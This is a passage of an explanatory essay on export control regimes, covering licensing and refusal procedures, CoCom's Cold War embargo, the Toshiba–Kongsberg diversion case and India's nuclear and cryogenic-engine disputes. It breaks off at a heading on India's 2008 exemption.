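# Export control regimes and the refusal of technology to states on geopolitical grounds, from CoCom to AI chips and model weights

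## How export control regimes work and whom they refuse

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get government permission, called a licence, before listed goods, software or technology leave the country. Governments apply these laws to weapons and to dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software or technology that also have military uses. For example, a machine tool that shapes car parts can also shape parts for a uranium centrifuge. In export control, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, rather than the item itself.

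UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to run export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution leaves most of the detail to national governments, many of which take it from the multilateral export control regimes. These are informal groups of supplier states that agree on common control lists and guidelines, which each member applies through its own law. The four regimes are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement.

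States impose many export controls outside the regimes. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a US Congressional Research Service report, Casey (2023) distinguishes multilateral coordination, open in principle to any state that accepts the conditions, from plurilateral coordination, in which a smaller, closed group of like-minded states adopts the same control. A state imposes a unilateral control when it acts alone. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes export controls from trade sanctions. Export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve general security aims, while sanctions target one state or buyer to change its behaviour. This distinction has become less clear because the United States and China now both aim export controls at particular states.

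### From application to refusal

A manufacturer might want to sell an isostatic press abroad. The machine squeezes material under equal pressure from every side and can be used in ordinary industry or in a nuclear weapons programme.

The firm starts with the control list. Isostatic presses are on the dual-use list attached to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, from the online course Nonproliferation eLearning, explains that list entries generally set technical thresholds, such as the accuracy of a machine tool, so that only equipment with the performance a weapons maker would want needs a licence. Members negotiate these thresholds and, by the group's own account, consider whether proliferators have sought an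 item, how many suppliers make it, and how much of it non-nuclear industry uses.

Whether the sale needs a licence then depends on the destination. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738* is a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, such as nuclear nonproliferation, missile technology and national security. If there is a mark where the press's reason for control meets the buyer's country, the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies.

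The application has to identify the end user (whoever will operate the press) and the end use (what they will use it for). Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines, the exporting government should obtain a statement from the end user saying how and where the press will be used, and an assurance that neither the press nor any replica of it will be used for a nuclear explosive or in a nuclear plant outside international inspection. If the buyer's country does not adhere to the guidelines, the exporting government should also secure a promise that nobody will pass the press to a third country without the exporting government's consent.

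Officials then judge whether the buyer's account is credible. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) contain a typical list of considerations, including whether the stated use suits the buyer, whether another government has refused the buyer before, whether the middlemen are credible, and whether the buyer can store the item securely. Much of this concerns diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported item to a forbidden user or country. Officials can also consider risks other than the one for which the item is controlled. In BIS's *Missile Technology FAQs*, guidance from before 2013, an exporter asks why the office refused a machine tool on missile grounds when the tool was not under missile controls. BIS answers that it can review any application for every proliferation concern.

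Governments decide most export applications case by case, but for a few items they apply a presumption of denial, meaning they refuse unless the applicant shows special reasons. The strictest example is the MTCR's Category I, which covers rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. Members apply an "unconditional strong presumption of denial" to these items whatever the purpose of the sale, and the guidelines ban any export of factories for making them. Less sensitive missile parts fall into Category II, where members decide case by case, with a strong presumption of denial if they judge that the buyer wants the item for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

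A buyer can avoid a control threshold by ordering a press that falls just below it. To deal with this, the regimes have adopted catch-all controls, which extend licensing to unlisted items when the likely end use is forbidden. Under the Australia Group's version, an exporter needs permission once its government informs it that an item may be for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. MTCR members made catch-all controls compulsory in 2003, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 2004.

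The catch-all can stop an unlisted item only if someone has intelligence about the buyer or the exporter asks questions. It also covers only the end uses that the law names. The BIS guidance describes a firm that had an offer to supply a gear-making machine to a tank and cannon factory in China. BIS replied that the catch-all rules of the time did not cover the manufacture of conventional arms, though the firm still had to find out whether the factory did any nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

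### The four regimes

| Regime | Founded | Subject | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; nuclear-related dual-use items | 48 governments |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the European Union |
| MTCR | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction; related dual-use items | 35 states |
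| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms; a broad range of dual-use items, including electronics and computers | 42 states |

Three of the four regimes grew out of worries about weapons of mass destruction. India's nuclear test of 1974 showed that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be used to make an explosive device, and seven supplier states began meeting in London the next year. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, trace the Australia Group to a 1984 UN investigation, which found that the makers of chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War had bought ingredients and equipment from several Western states. The Group of Seven industrial powers set up the MTCR to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads.

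Unlike the other three regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement began as a replacement for CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states kept technology from the Soviet bloc. Russia was a founding member. According to its founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Its dual-use list is the broadest of the four, and its subject is the closest to computer chips.

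The regimes rest on political commitments rather than treaties. No court enforces these commitments, and the MTCR has no system for checking compliance. Decisions need consensus, so a single member can block a new list entry or a new applicant, and Russia has blocked additions to the lists. But consensus also makes members more likely to carry out what they have agreed.

Each government makes its own licensing decisions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group's official description of itself, states that the group takes no collective decisions on licence applications. Refusals therefore come from individual member governments, acting under national law and using the regime's guidelines, rather than from the regime itself.

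The Australia Group's *Membership* criteria include good standing in the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, a working licensing system, and legal penalties that the state is willing to impose. An applicant must also make, export or transship controlled items, and every existing member must agree to admit it. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the other three regimes. It applied to all three in the 2000s, but the applications stalled because members doubted its record on proliferation. Membership gives a state a say in the rules but no right to buy from other members. MTCR members, for example, have expressly affirmed that none of them has to supply another.

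### What happens after a refusal

A buyer whose application fails in one country can try another. To make this harder, regime members notify one another of refusals, and three regimes add a "no-undercut" rule. Under the Australia Group's rule, if one member has refused an application, another must consult that member before granting an "essentially identical" one. For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same or similar specifications and performance, and the same consignee. The consultation requirement ends when the original refusal expires or the refusing government withdraws it. The MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group also require prior consultation.

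These rules require a government to consult before licensing an export that another government has refused, but they do not oblige it to refuse as well. Through the consultation, it learns the other government's reasons before it issues any licence, which makes it harder to sell in ignorance or in secret. The Australia Group's rule does not apply to catch-all refusals, which leaves a gap for unlisted goods. BIS describes the same limit in the MTCR, but adds that many countries take such refusals into account anyway.

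Wassenaar has no equivalent rule, so a refusal by one member does not bind the others. A member that approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of another's refusal has to report the approval, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, but by then it has already issued the licence. Members report individual refusals only for the more sensitive dual-use items. For most of the list, they report only totals, twice a year. Wassenaar therefore has the weakest protection against undercutting of any of the regimes, although it covers the widest range of commercially valuable technology.

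### Conduct, status and capacity

An eligibility requirement is something a state must be or do to receive a controlled technology. Some requirements concern conduct, meaning the treaties a state has signed and whether it keeps them. Others concern status, such as whether the state is an ally of the supplier or under an arms embargo. A third kind concerns the capacity of the state's institutions, above all whether its customs service and licensing office can stop a sensitive item from leaving the country again.

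The clearest requirement on a buyer's conduct dates from 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that its members would supply items on its main nuclear list to a state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if that state accepted "full-scope safeguards". Under these, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all of the state's current and future nuclear activities. Two years later the group added a principle that is harder for a buyer to meet. Whatever treaties the buyer has joined, the exporting government must itself be satisfied that the transfer will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

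Suppliers later began to consider whether a receiving state had the capacity to control its own exports. In 2003 the seizure of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya exposed the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had sold enrichment technology abroad. The case strengthened support for tighter export controls everywhere, since one supplier's caution achieves little if the goods are then diverted from another country. In 2005 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made effective export controls in the receiving state a criterion for nuclear supply and a factor to weigh for dual-use items. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, suppliers also consider controls in states that a shipment only passes through. A well-meaning government can still fall short if its customs service lacks the money or trained staff to enforce controls.

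The regimes' own texts, which SIPRI calls "country-agnostic", mostly don't refer to a country's status, but national laws do. In the US, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into lettered groups that help determine which exports need a licence and which exceptions an exporter may use. Groups A:1 to A:4 roughly follow membership of the four regimes. Footnotes in an earlier version, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2021), left Russia out of the Wassenaar and MTCR groups, and both Russia and China out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group column, although each belonged to the regimes in question. Group A:5, whose members enjoy easier licensing, doesn't follow the membership of any regime. The D groups are for countries of concern, and D:5 lists those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

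A country's group can change with its relations with Washington. Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026, when BIS (2026) amended the table to match the end of the US arms embargo. The law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends the EAR to Remove Arms Embargo Designation on Cambodia* quotes the official reasons, which include "renewed engagement with the United States on defense cooperation". In July 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026), BIS removed the United Arab Emirates from the groups for chemical and biological concern (D:3) and missile concern (D:4) and added it to A:5, although the Emirates do not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the MTCR or Wassenaar. The stated purpose was "enhanced favorable treatment". Such changes can affect which exports need a licence. According to BIS's older guidance, the US catch-all for missiles requires a licence even for an unlisted item if it is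 for a rocket or drone with a range of 300 km or more in a D:4 country.

The categories overlap in practice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* describes a US memorandum that supports the sale of some Category I missiles and drones to "certain partners with strong export control systems". To qualify, a state must be a partner and also have the capacity to control exports.

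Many governments subject to export controls consider them unfair. Developing states have complained to the UN General Assembly that the controls infringe their right to nuclear technology for peaceful uses (Maletta 2025). China has made a similar complaint about export control regimes in general. The Nuclear Suppliers Group answers that its members have refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside IAEA inspection. It adds that most of its members are also importers and give the same assurances as any other importer.

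That is a reasonable defence, but it rests on the suppliers' own count, which outsiders can do little to check because the group's deliberations are confidential. A count of formal refusals also leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused. Nor does the defence address the objection that non-members had no part in writing the rules, a concern the group says it understands.

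### When another supplier can sell

Refusing an export achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, which Casey gives as the main reason for coordinating controls. He says uncoordinated controls are less effective but not useless, since removing one supplier may still raise the price. Coordination matters even for a product that only one country makes, because a buyer in a friendly country may re-export it. It matters less when a government mainly wants to signal disapproval or to keep its own firms out of a trade it finds wrong.

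When a state imposes controls alone, its exporters also lose orders to foreign rivals, other customers start to see them as unreliable, and the target has a reason to build its own industry. A 2007 US Defense Department report concluded that strict controls had helped create foreign competitors to the American space industry, though some analysts dispute this. The overall cost is hard to estimate. Casey cites a survey from 2000 in which estimates of the direct losses ranged from 0.007% to 0.2% of US national income, and these estimates left out slower effects on innovation and growth.

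A state that fears other countries will sell what it refuses to sell can seek consensus in a regime, which may take years and may fail if the target is a member. It can instead make a deal with the few other countries that produce the item. The United States has one more option, the foreign direct product rule, which requires licences for goods that other countries make with American technology or equipment.

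A chip made in an Asian factory with no American parts may still fall under US export law because of how it was made. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, this can happen in two ways. The chip may be the "direct product" of specified US-controlled technology or software, meaning the immediate result of using it. Or it may come from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a direct product. The output of a production machine built with controlled American technology can therefore fall under US export law, even if the machine is abroad and belongs to a foreign firm.

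When an item falls under US law, the seller must still check the item, destination, end use and end user to determine whether a licence is needed. BIS has written several versions of the rule for different targets, and its *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* compares them. One version concerns certain companies on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that face extra licensing requirements. It applies to foreign-made items produced with specified US electronics, computer or telecommunications technology when the seller knows they will go into equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders, or when such a company is a party to the deal.

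The United States can apply the rule without consensus or any foreign government's consent, and can use it to stop a foreign factory from selling what an American one may not. The rule's power depends on how hard American technology is to replace. If a supplier can make the same product without the specified American technology, software or equipment, the rule doesn't apply, and the United States has to persuade that supplier's government to block the sale.

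## CoCom: refusing technology to the communist states, 1949–1994

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. It began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 and closed on 31 March 1994. Casey classes it as plurilateral, despite its name.

British and French officials led the first negotiations with other Western European governments in 1949 because they were worried by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb. US officials preferred to stay in the background because they thought an Anglo-French proposal was more likely to be accepted. CoCom eventually had 17 members: every NATO state except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

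### Three secret lists

CoCom had no treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubted that a written agreement had ever existed. Members agreed to follow decisions they had approved unanimously, and each government applied them through its own law.

The United States revealed CoCom's existence in 1953, when members of Congress were complaining that the allies were doing too little, but the committee never published its lists. Outsiders reconstructed them by comparing the members' national lists. Several European governments would have struggled to defend a public embargo at home, and it might have provoked Soviet retaliation. As late as 1979, West German officials expected CoCom to collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

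The munitions list covered arms, and the atomic energy list covered reactors, their components and sources of fissile material. Members seldom argued about either. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which contained dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. In the 1970s this list had three grades. Members needed the committee's permission to sell top-grade items to a communist state. They could sell middle-grade items up to a fixed quantity, and bottom-grade items if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

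The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members had cut it to 118 by July 1958, and it had 149 in 1976. These changes reflected a disagreement about the embargo's purpose. American officials often wanted to slow the whole Soviet economy, while most European governments wanted to withhold only goods of clear military value. The Americans also had less trade to lose. According to Casey, US exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million a year to less than $10 million between 1947 and 1952.

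The European view mostly prevailed. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study by the US National Academies, lists the three tests for a strategic item that members set out in 1978. An item qualified if it was designed for military systems, if it embodied unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, or if communist states were so short of it that they could not close the gap in reasonable time during a war.

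### A veto over other countries' sales

A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet factory applied first to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception. Delegates met weekly to consider these requests, and any member could block a sale by objecting. None of today's four regimes gives its members this power over one another's exports.

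Members rarely used the veto. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The low number understates the veto's effect, because governments withdrew some requests and firms had little reason to pursue sales they expected to lose. Still, the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, when computers made up 63% of it.

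The United States was the strictest member, but it also submitted about half of all requests, probably because its firms led the world in computers. It often answered other members' requests late, and some allies suspected that American officials were delaying foreign sales to help American firms. A National Academies panel looked for evidence of this on visits to Europe and Asia, and reported in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) that it had found none.

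A government could override the committee by declaring a national interest exception, but members did this only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, they did not bring awkward cases to CoCom. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) gives the example of the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker that asked in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then relented because France could supply similar presses, and took the case to CoCom. French exporters had already sold such machines without CoCom's approval, but France had never admitted to the sales, so the committee turned down the American request.

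### Why the allies complied

One explanation for the allies' cooperation is American aid. With the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to communist states. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The United States never carried out the threat, but this doesn't prove that the allies always obeyed, because when it agreed to an exception in CoCom, the president could cite that exception as a reason to continue aid.

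The political scientist Michael Mastanduno gives a different explanation in *Economic Containment* (1992), which Casey summarises. Western European governments were willing to give up some trade for their security, but not if a neighbour would sell what they withheld. CoCom kept each government informed of what the others would embargo, so it could judge whether its own restraint was worthwhile. Secrecy helped because governments could take part without having to defend the arrangement in public.

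Mastanduno's explanation accounts better for CoCom's long life. When the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed officials and businessmen in the late 1970s, American aid no longer gave the United States any leverage, yet West German and French officials still considered CoCom useful. Some West Germans thought Japan would be less careful without it. The agency suggested that Japan had its own reason to stay, since the list gave it an excuse to refuse awkward requests from the Soviet Union or China. However, the agency described its interviews as impressionistic, and American pressure had not disappeared. French firms that used American technology still needed US permission to re-export it.

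Such pressure worked poorly when the allies did not share the aim. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. The contract eventually went to a French company, and Carter reversed his decision the following April.

### Which states faced refusal

CoCom restricted exports based on the destination country. Members decided together which countries were proscribed, meaning subject to the embargo, and the list hardly changed in forty years. A Soviet buyer who promised to use a computer only in a hospital might win an exception for that sale, but a country could get off the list only by leaving the communist bloc.

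During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee, which applied tighter rules to China and North Korea than to the Soviet Union and its European allies. Britain disliked this "China differential" and increasingly used the exceptions procedure to get round it. In April 1957, the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1957) reported that the United States was ready to ease the allied rules if members also tightened the exceptions procedure, but would keep its own total embargo on China. Britain broke with the stricter rules that year, and CoCom then applied the same controls to China as to the Soviet Union.

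In 1979 West German officials feared that a new differential, this time in China's favour, might destroy CoCom, because they believed the group could last only if members treated all communist countries equally. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, the United States persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions for Soviet purchases of goods under the general embargo. In 1985 CoCom agreed to review requests for exports to China faster and to let members sell it more advanced goods without full review, up to a threshold known as the China Green Line.

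China was still a communist state on the proscribed list, but it received better treatment because its relations with the West had improved while Moscow's had worsened. CoCom survived the change. The easing was limited, and the United States tightened its own licensing for China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

Neutral countries could buy Western technology, but a lax customs service in Austria or Singapore could give the Soviet Union a way round the embargo. CoCom therefore asked these countries to issue reliable import and delivery certificates, control re-exports of CoCom goods, control their own exports of similar goods, allow checks before and after a sale, and help with enforcement. From the mid-1980s, the United States unilaterally rewarded Austria, Finland, Singapore, Sweden and Switzerland with easier licensing, introduced in stages. CoCom as a group offered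 cooperating countries no economic benefit and imposed no real penalty on those that did not cooperate.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The most damaging known breach of CoCom's rules in the 1980s followed a leak from the US Navy. John Walker's spy ring revealed to Moscow how well American forces could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Quieter propellers needed precisely cut blades, and Soviet buyers began looking in the West for machines that could cut them.

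According to Wrubel, a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, early in 1980. Wako Koeki found a supplier in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, which made a milling machine with nine independently controlled axes. Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms company, agreed to provide the computers that guided the machines. In 1981 the parties negotiated contracts for four machines of this model, which cost $4 million to $5 million each.

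CoCom's rules barred the sale, so the sellers deceived their governments. They described the machines as two-axis models, which the rules allowed, for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Some of the equipment went to a nearby naval shipyard. Japan's trade ministry was solely responsible for export licences, and none of its inspectors questioned the application or noticed that the machine shipped was not the one on the permit. The deliveries took place in late 1983 and early 1984, according to the 1991 National Academies study.

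Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. Japanese officials said the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money for his silence in December 1985, received none, and wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had uncovered the sale from clues. The public learned of it in April 1987 from a Detroit newspaper.

One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years to counter the gain. Another estimate put the cost of adapting American detection equipment at more than $10 billion. Japan disputed the American view of the damage. The highest figures are weak evidence of what the machines contributed, because Soviet designers had also made their own advances and the figures circulated while Congress was deciding how to punish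 Toshiba.

The sale involved no American goods, and US export law did not apply to it. Congress threatened the companies' access to the American market instead. Several members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The Senate approved a ban of two to five years on imports from the whole Toshiba and Kongsberg groups, but the Reagan administration opposed it, as did large American companies that did business with Toshiba, including IBM and General Electric.

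The final sanctions were narrower. Under *Executive Order 12661* (1988), the US government stopped buying from the two subsidiaries and their parent companies for three years, with some exceptions, but banned imports only from the subsidiaries. The United States imposed these penalties unilaterally for breaches of Japanese and Norwegian law. The 1988 trade act also allowed similar penalties against other foreign firms that broke CoCom's rules.

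Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trade with the Soviet bloc for a year and raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five. It also planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway had six licensing officials, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office. The Norwegian government closed Kongsberg's trading company and reviewed every export licence the group had received since 1970. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian investigators had found a much wider pattern of illegal sales, involving several Western companies.

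In January 1988 CoCom set up a working group to bring members' licensing and enforcement up to a common standard. Members agreed in 1990 to meet the standard in full by April 1991. The committee still could not punish a member that failed to do so.

### Delay to the Soviet Union and cost to the West

Nobody can observe how fast Soviet technology would have advanced without the embargo. The National Academies panel of 1987 judged CoCom "a reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" instrument. It thought that exports through non-member countries were the weakest part of the system and that the industrial list was too long to enforce. It also wanted members to be able to remove items without a unanimous vote. Under the unanimity rule, one member's objection could keep a control in place after most members had stopped believing in it, and they might then enforce it carelessly.

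The 1991 National Academies panel, with access to classified intelligence, found that the Soviet Union remained at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies. According to official US estimates, the United States led in 15 of 20 military-related fields in 1990, up from 13 in 1986, although the Soviet Union had taken the lead in two fields for the first time.

The gap had persisted despite extensive leakage. Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet agencies met more than 3,500 specific requests from their industries for Western hardware and documents. By Soviet estimates, about 70% of the items were subject to export controls. The lag is weak evidence that the embargo worked, because Soviet industry also had trouble applying and spreading the technology it did obtain. The best case for the controls concerns a few machines that removed a bottleneck in production. Soviet buyers made great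 efforts to get Toshiba's milling machines, which suggests that the Soviet Union could not easily make them or find substitutes.

By 1990 the Soviet Union was acquiring most of its foreign technology through diversion and through legal purchases in countries outside CoCom. For example, it could legally buy personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea. CoCom could do little to restrict a product once firms outside its member countries had learned to make it.

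The cost to Western firms is also uncertain. In a study for the 1987 panel, the economic consultant William Finan estimated that controls had cost the US economy $9.3 billion in direct short-run losses in 1985. *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that his estimate came to 188,000 lost jobs and a total loss of $17.1 billion once he included the effects on other businesses. European companies told the panel that they were switching to suppliers outside the United States to avoid American controls.

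Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary whose office oversaw export controls, denounced the report. Supporters of controls pointed instead to the cost of Soviet acquisitions of Western technology. *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that these acquisitions added $20 billion to $50 billion a year to Western defence budgets.

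The two sets of figures cannot settle the argument. Lost sales usually overstate the harm to an economy, as the Congressional Research Service (2000) explains, because the economy loses only the gains from trade on those sales, generally a fraction of their value. The Pentagon's estimate measures the harm from technology that got through, but not how much more would have got through without controls or how much the controls saved.

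### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom began to treat Eastern European countries differently as their communist governments fell. In June 1990 members agreed to replace the industrial list with a shorter "core list" and to ease some controls for Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland. They promised broader concessions to countries that posed less of a threat and had safeguards for imported technology. After leaving the bloc, a country still had to show that it could stop goods from reaching the Soviet Union.

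The Soviet collapse in 1991 removed CoCom's main reason for existing. Mastanduno wrote in 1992 that Western Europe had little reason to stay interested in a strategic embargo without a direct military threat. Many allies came to see CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to work on removing barriers to Russia's access to high technology, and CoCom's members began negotiating a successor that November.

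CoCom's members closed it before they had finished negotiating a successor, but agreed to keep their controls in place in the meantime. The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was approved in December 1995 and began operating in 1996. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, the Nuclear Suppliers Group took over CoCom's atomic energy list, while Wassenaar adopted the munitions list in a slightly different form and replaced the industrial list with a narrower dual-use list.

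The Wassenaar Arrangement did not keep CoCom's veto over members' exports. If American officials objected to a French computer sale under CoCom, France had to drop it or openly defy the committee, whereas under Wassenaar it could approve the sale and report it afterwards.

The United States insisted that countries adopt, as a condition of membership, a national policy against supplying arms or sensitive technology for military use to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Lynn Davis, the US under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said in 1996 that every participating country had such a policy. The condition did not cover China, so the United States would have to persuade other suppliers one by one to refuse a Chinese buyer.

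## India: refused, exempted, then admitted to three regimes

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Between 1974 and 2018, supplier states refused India nuclear and missile technology, exempted it from their strictest nuclear rule, and then let it into three of the four regimes. India kept its weapons programme throughout, so if the suppliers were applying neutral rules impartially, something else in its conduct should explain the change.

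### The 1974 test and full-scope safeguards

India made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The reactor used American heavy water, which slows neutrons enough to keep a chain reaction going. India called the explosive a "peaceful nuclear device". According to *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024), Canada's agreement with India may have permitted such an explosion, but the American agreement expressly ruled it out.

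Canada and the United States cut back their nuclear exports to India after its nuclear test. With France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and West Germany, they also founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Under these guidelines, a buyer had to accept inspection of the reactors and materials it imported, but could keep inspectors out of the rest of its nuclear programme. The group was then inactive until 1991. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) argues from newly released archives that the group was incomplete until the 1990s, and attributes the delay to France.

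In 1992 the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear supply, which extended inspection to plants a state had built without foreign help. Inspecting only imported reactors leaves a gap, because a state that can buy fuel for its power stations can save its own uranium for bombs. A committee at the 1990 NPT review conference had recommended the condition, and the United States pressed the group to adopt it.

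The new condition exempted only the nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, which are those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China had done so in 1964, and it joined the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state in 1992. India, which the condition didn't mention, first exploded a device seven years after that date. It could meet the condition only by opening its weapons programme to inspectors, which in practice meant giving the programme up.

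Some suppliers found ways around the condition. Russia supplied fuel for an Indian power plant after 1992, saying that refusing would create a safety risk. China sold power reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, and said the contracts predated the rule. Many members objected to these sales, but the group could not stop them. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the members discussed the tests and reaffirmed their guidelines.

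### The cryogenic engine dispute

India's space programme came into conflict with the missile regime at about the same time. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Soviet space industry. According to *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian magazine The Week, ISRO would receive two complete cryogenic rocket stages and the technology to make more. These stages burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more push per kilogram than ordinary rocket fuels. ISRO wanted them for a launcher that could carry communications satellites to high orbits.

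The MTCR rates a rocket engine by its total impulse, which is its thrust multiplied by the time it burns. Engines of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more belong to Category I, where members apply their strongest presumption of denial. The Week puts the Russian stage at about 50 times that threshold. The contract's figures support this, since 12.5 tonnes of propellant leaving the engine at roughly 4.5 kilometres per second would give about 56 million newton-seconds.

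Neither India nor Russia belonged to the MTCR, although Russia had agreed to follow its guidelines. S. K. Singh, a former Indian foreign secretary, asks in The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* (1992) who the Americans are "to say they will have missiles and nobody else will". India insisted that the engines were for launching satellites, and no country had fielded a missile with a hydrogen-burning engine. Liquid hydrogen boils away unless it is kept extremely cold, which makes it a poor fuel for a missile that must be kept ready to launch.

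The US State Department considered the purpose irrelevant. *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions* (Scherr, 1992), a report for the US government's information service, quotes the department's deputy spokesman, Richard Boucher, as saying there was "no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes". Controls therefore had to depend on the technology. Boucher also said that all the regime's members had concluded that the sale was inconsistent with the guidelines.

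On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. For two years, neither could receive exports under US licence, sell goods to the United States or win US government contracts. Other members had shared in the judgement on the sale, but the United States imposed the penalties alone, and an American official did not know whether any other member would follow. As Boucher described it, the US law covered sales by one non-member to another, so Washington took account of who was trading as well as what they traded.

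Russia held out for more than a year. The Clinton administration threatened Russia with further sanctions in June 1993, but offered it the prospect of billions of dollars in space business, including launches of American commercial satellites. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993) reported that the American and Russian governments reached agreement late on 15 July. Russia would apply to join the MTCR and could still ship some engines, but would withhold the know-how and equipment for making them. The next day, a Russian official gave India's ambassador in Moscow a paper that invoked the contract's force majeure clause, which excuses a party from its obligations in unforeseen circumstances.

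This compromise fits the regime's guidelines fairly well, which forbid outright only the sale of production plants. It also removed most of what India had paid for. Estimates of the contract's value ranged from $120 million to $350 million, while one American official thought the engines alone might sell for $2 million or $3 million each.

Russia later agreed to supply seven engines without the technology, according to an Indian minister quoted in The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. Some Indian space scientists claimed that their colleagues had already obtained the drawings. Even so, India's own cryogenic engine did not fly successfully until 5 January 2014. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) argues that this should have happened two decades earlier. The refusal probably caused a shorter delay than that, since India would have needed time to master the technology even with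 Russian help.

### The 2008 exemption

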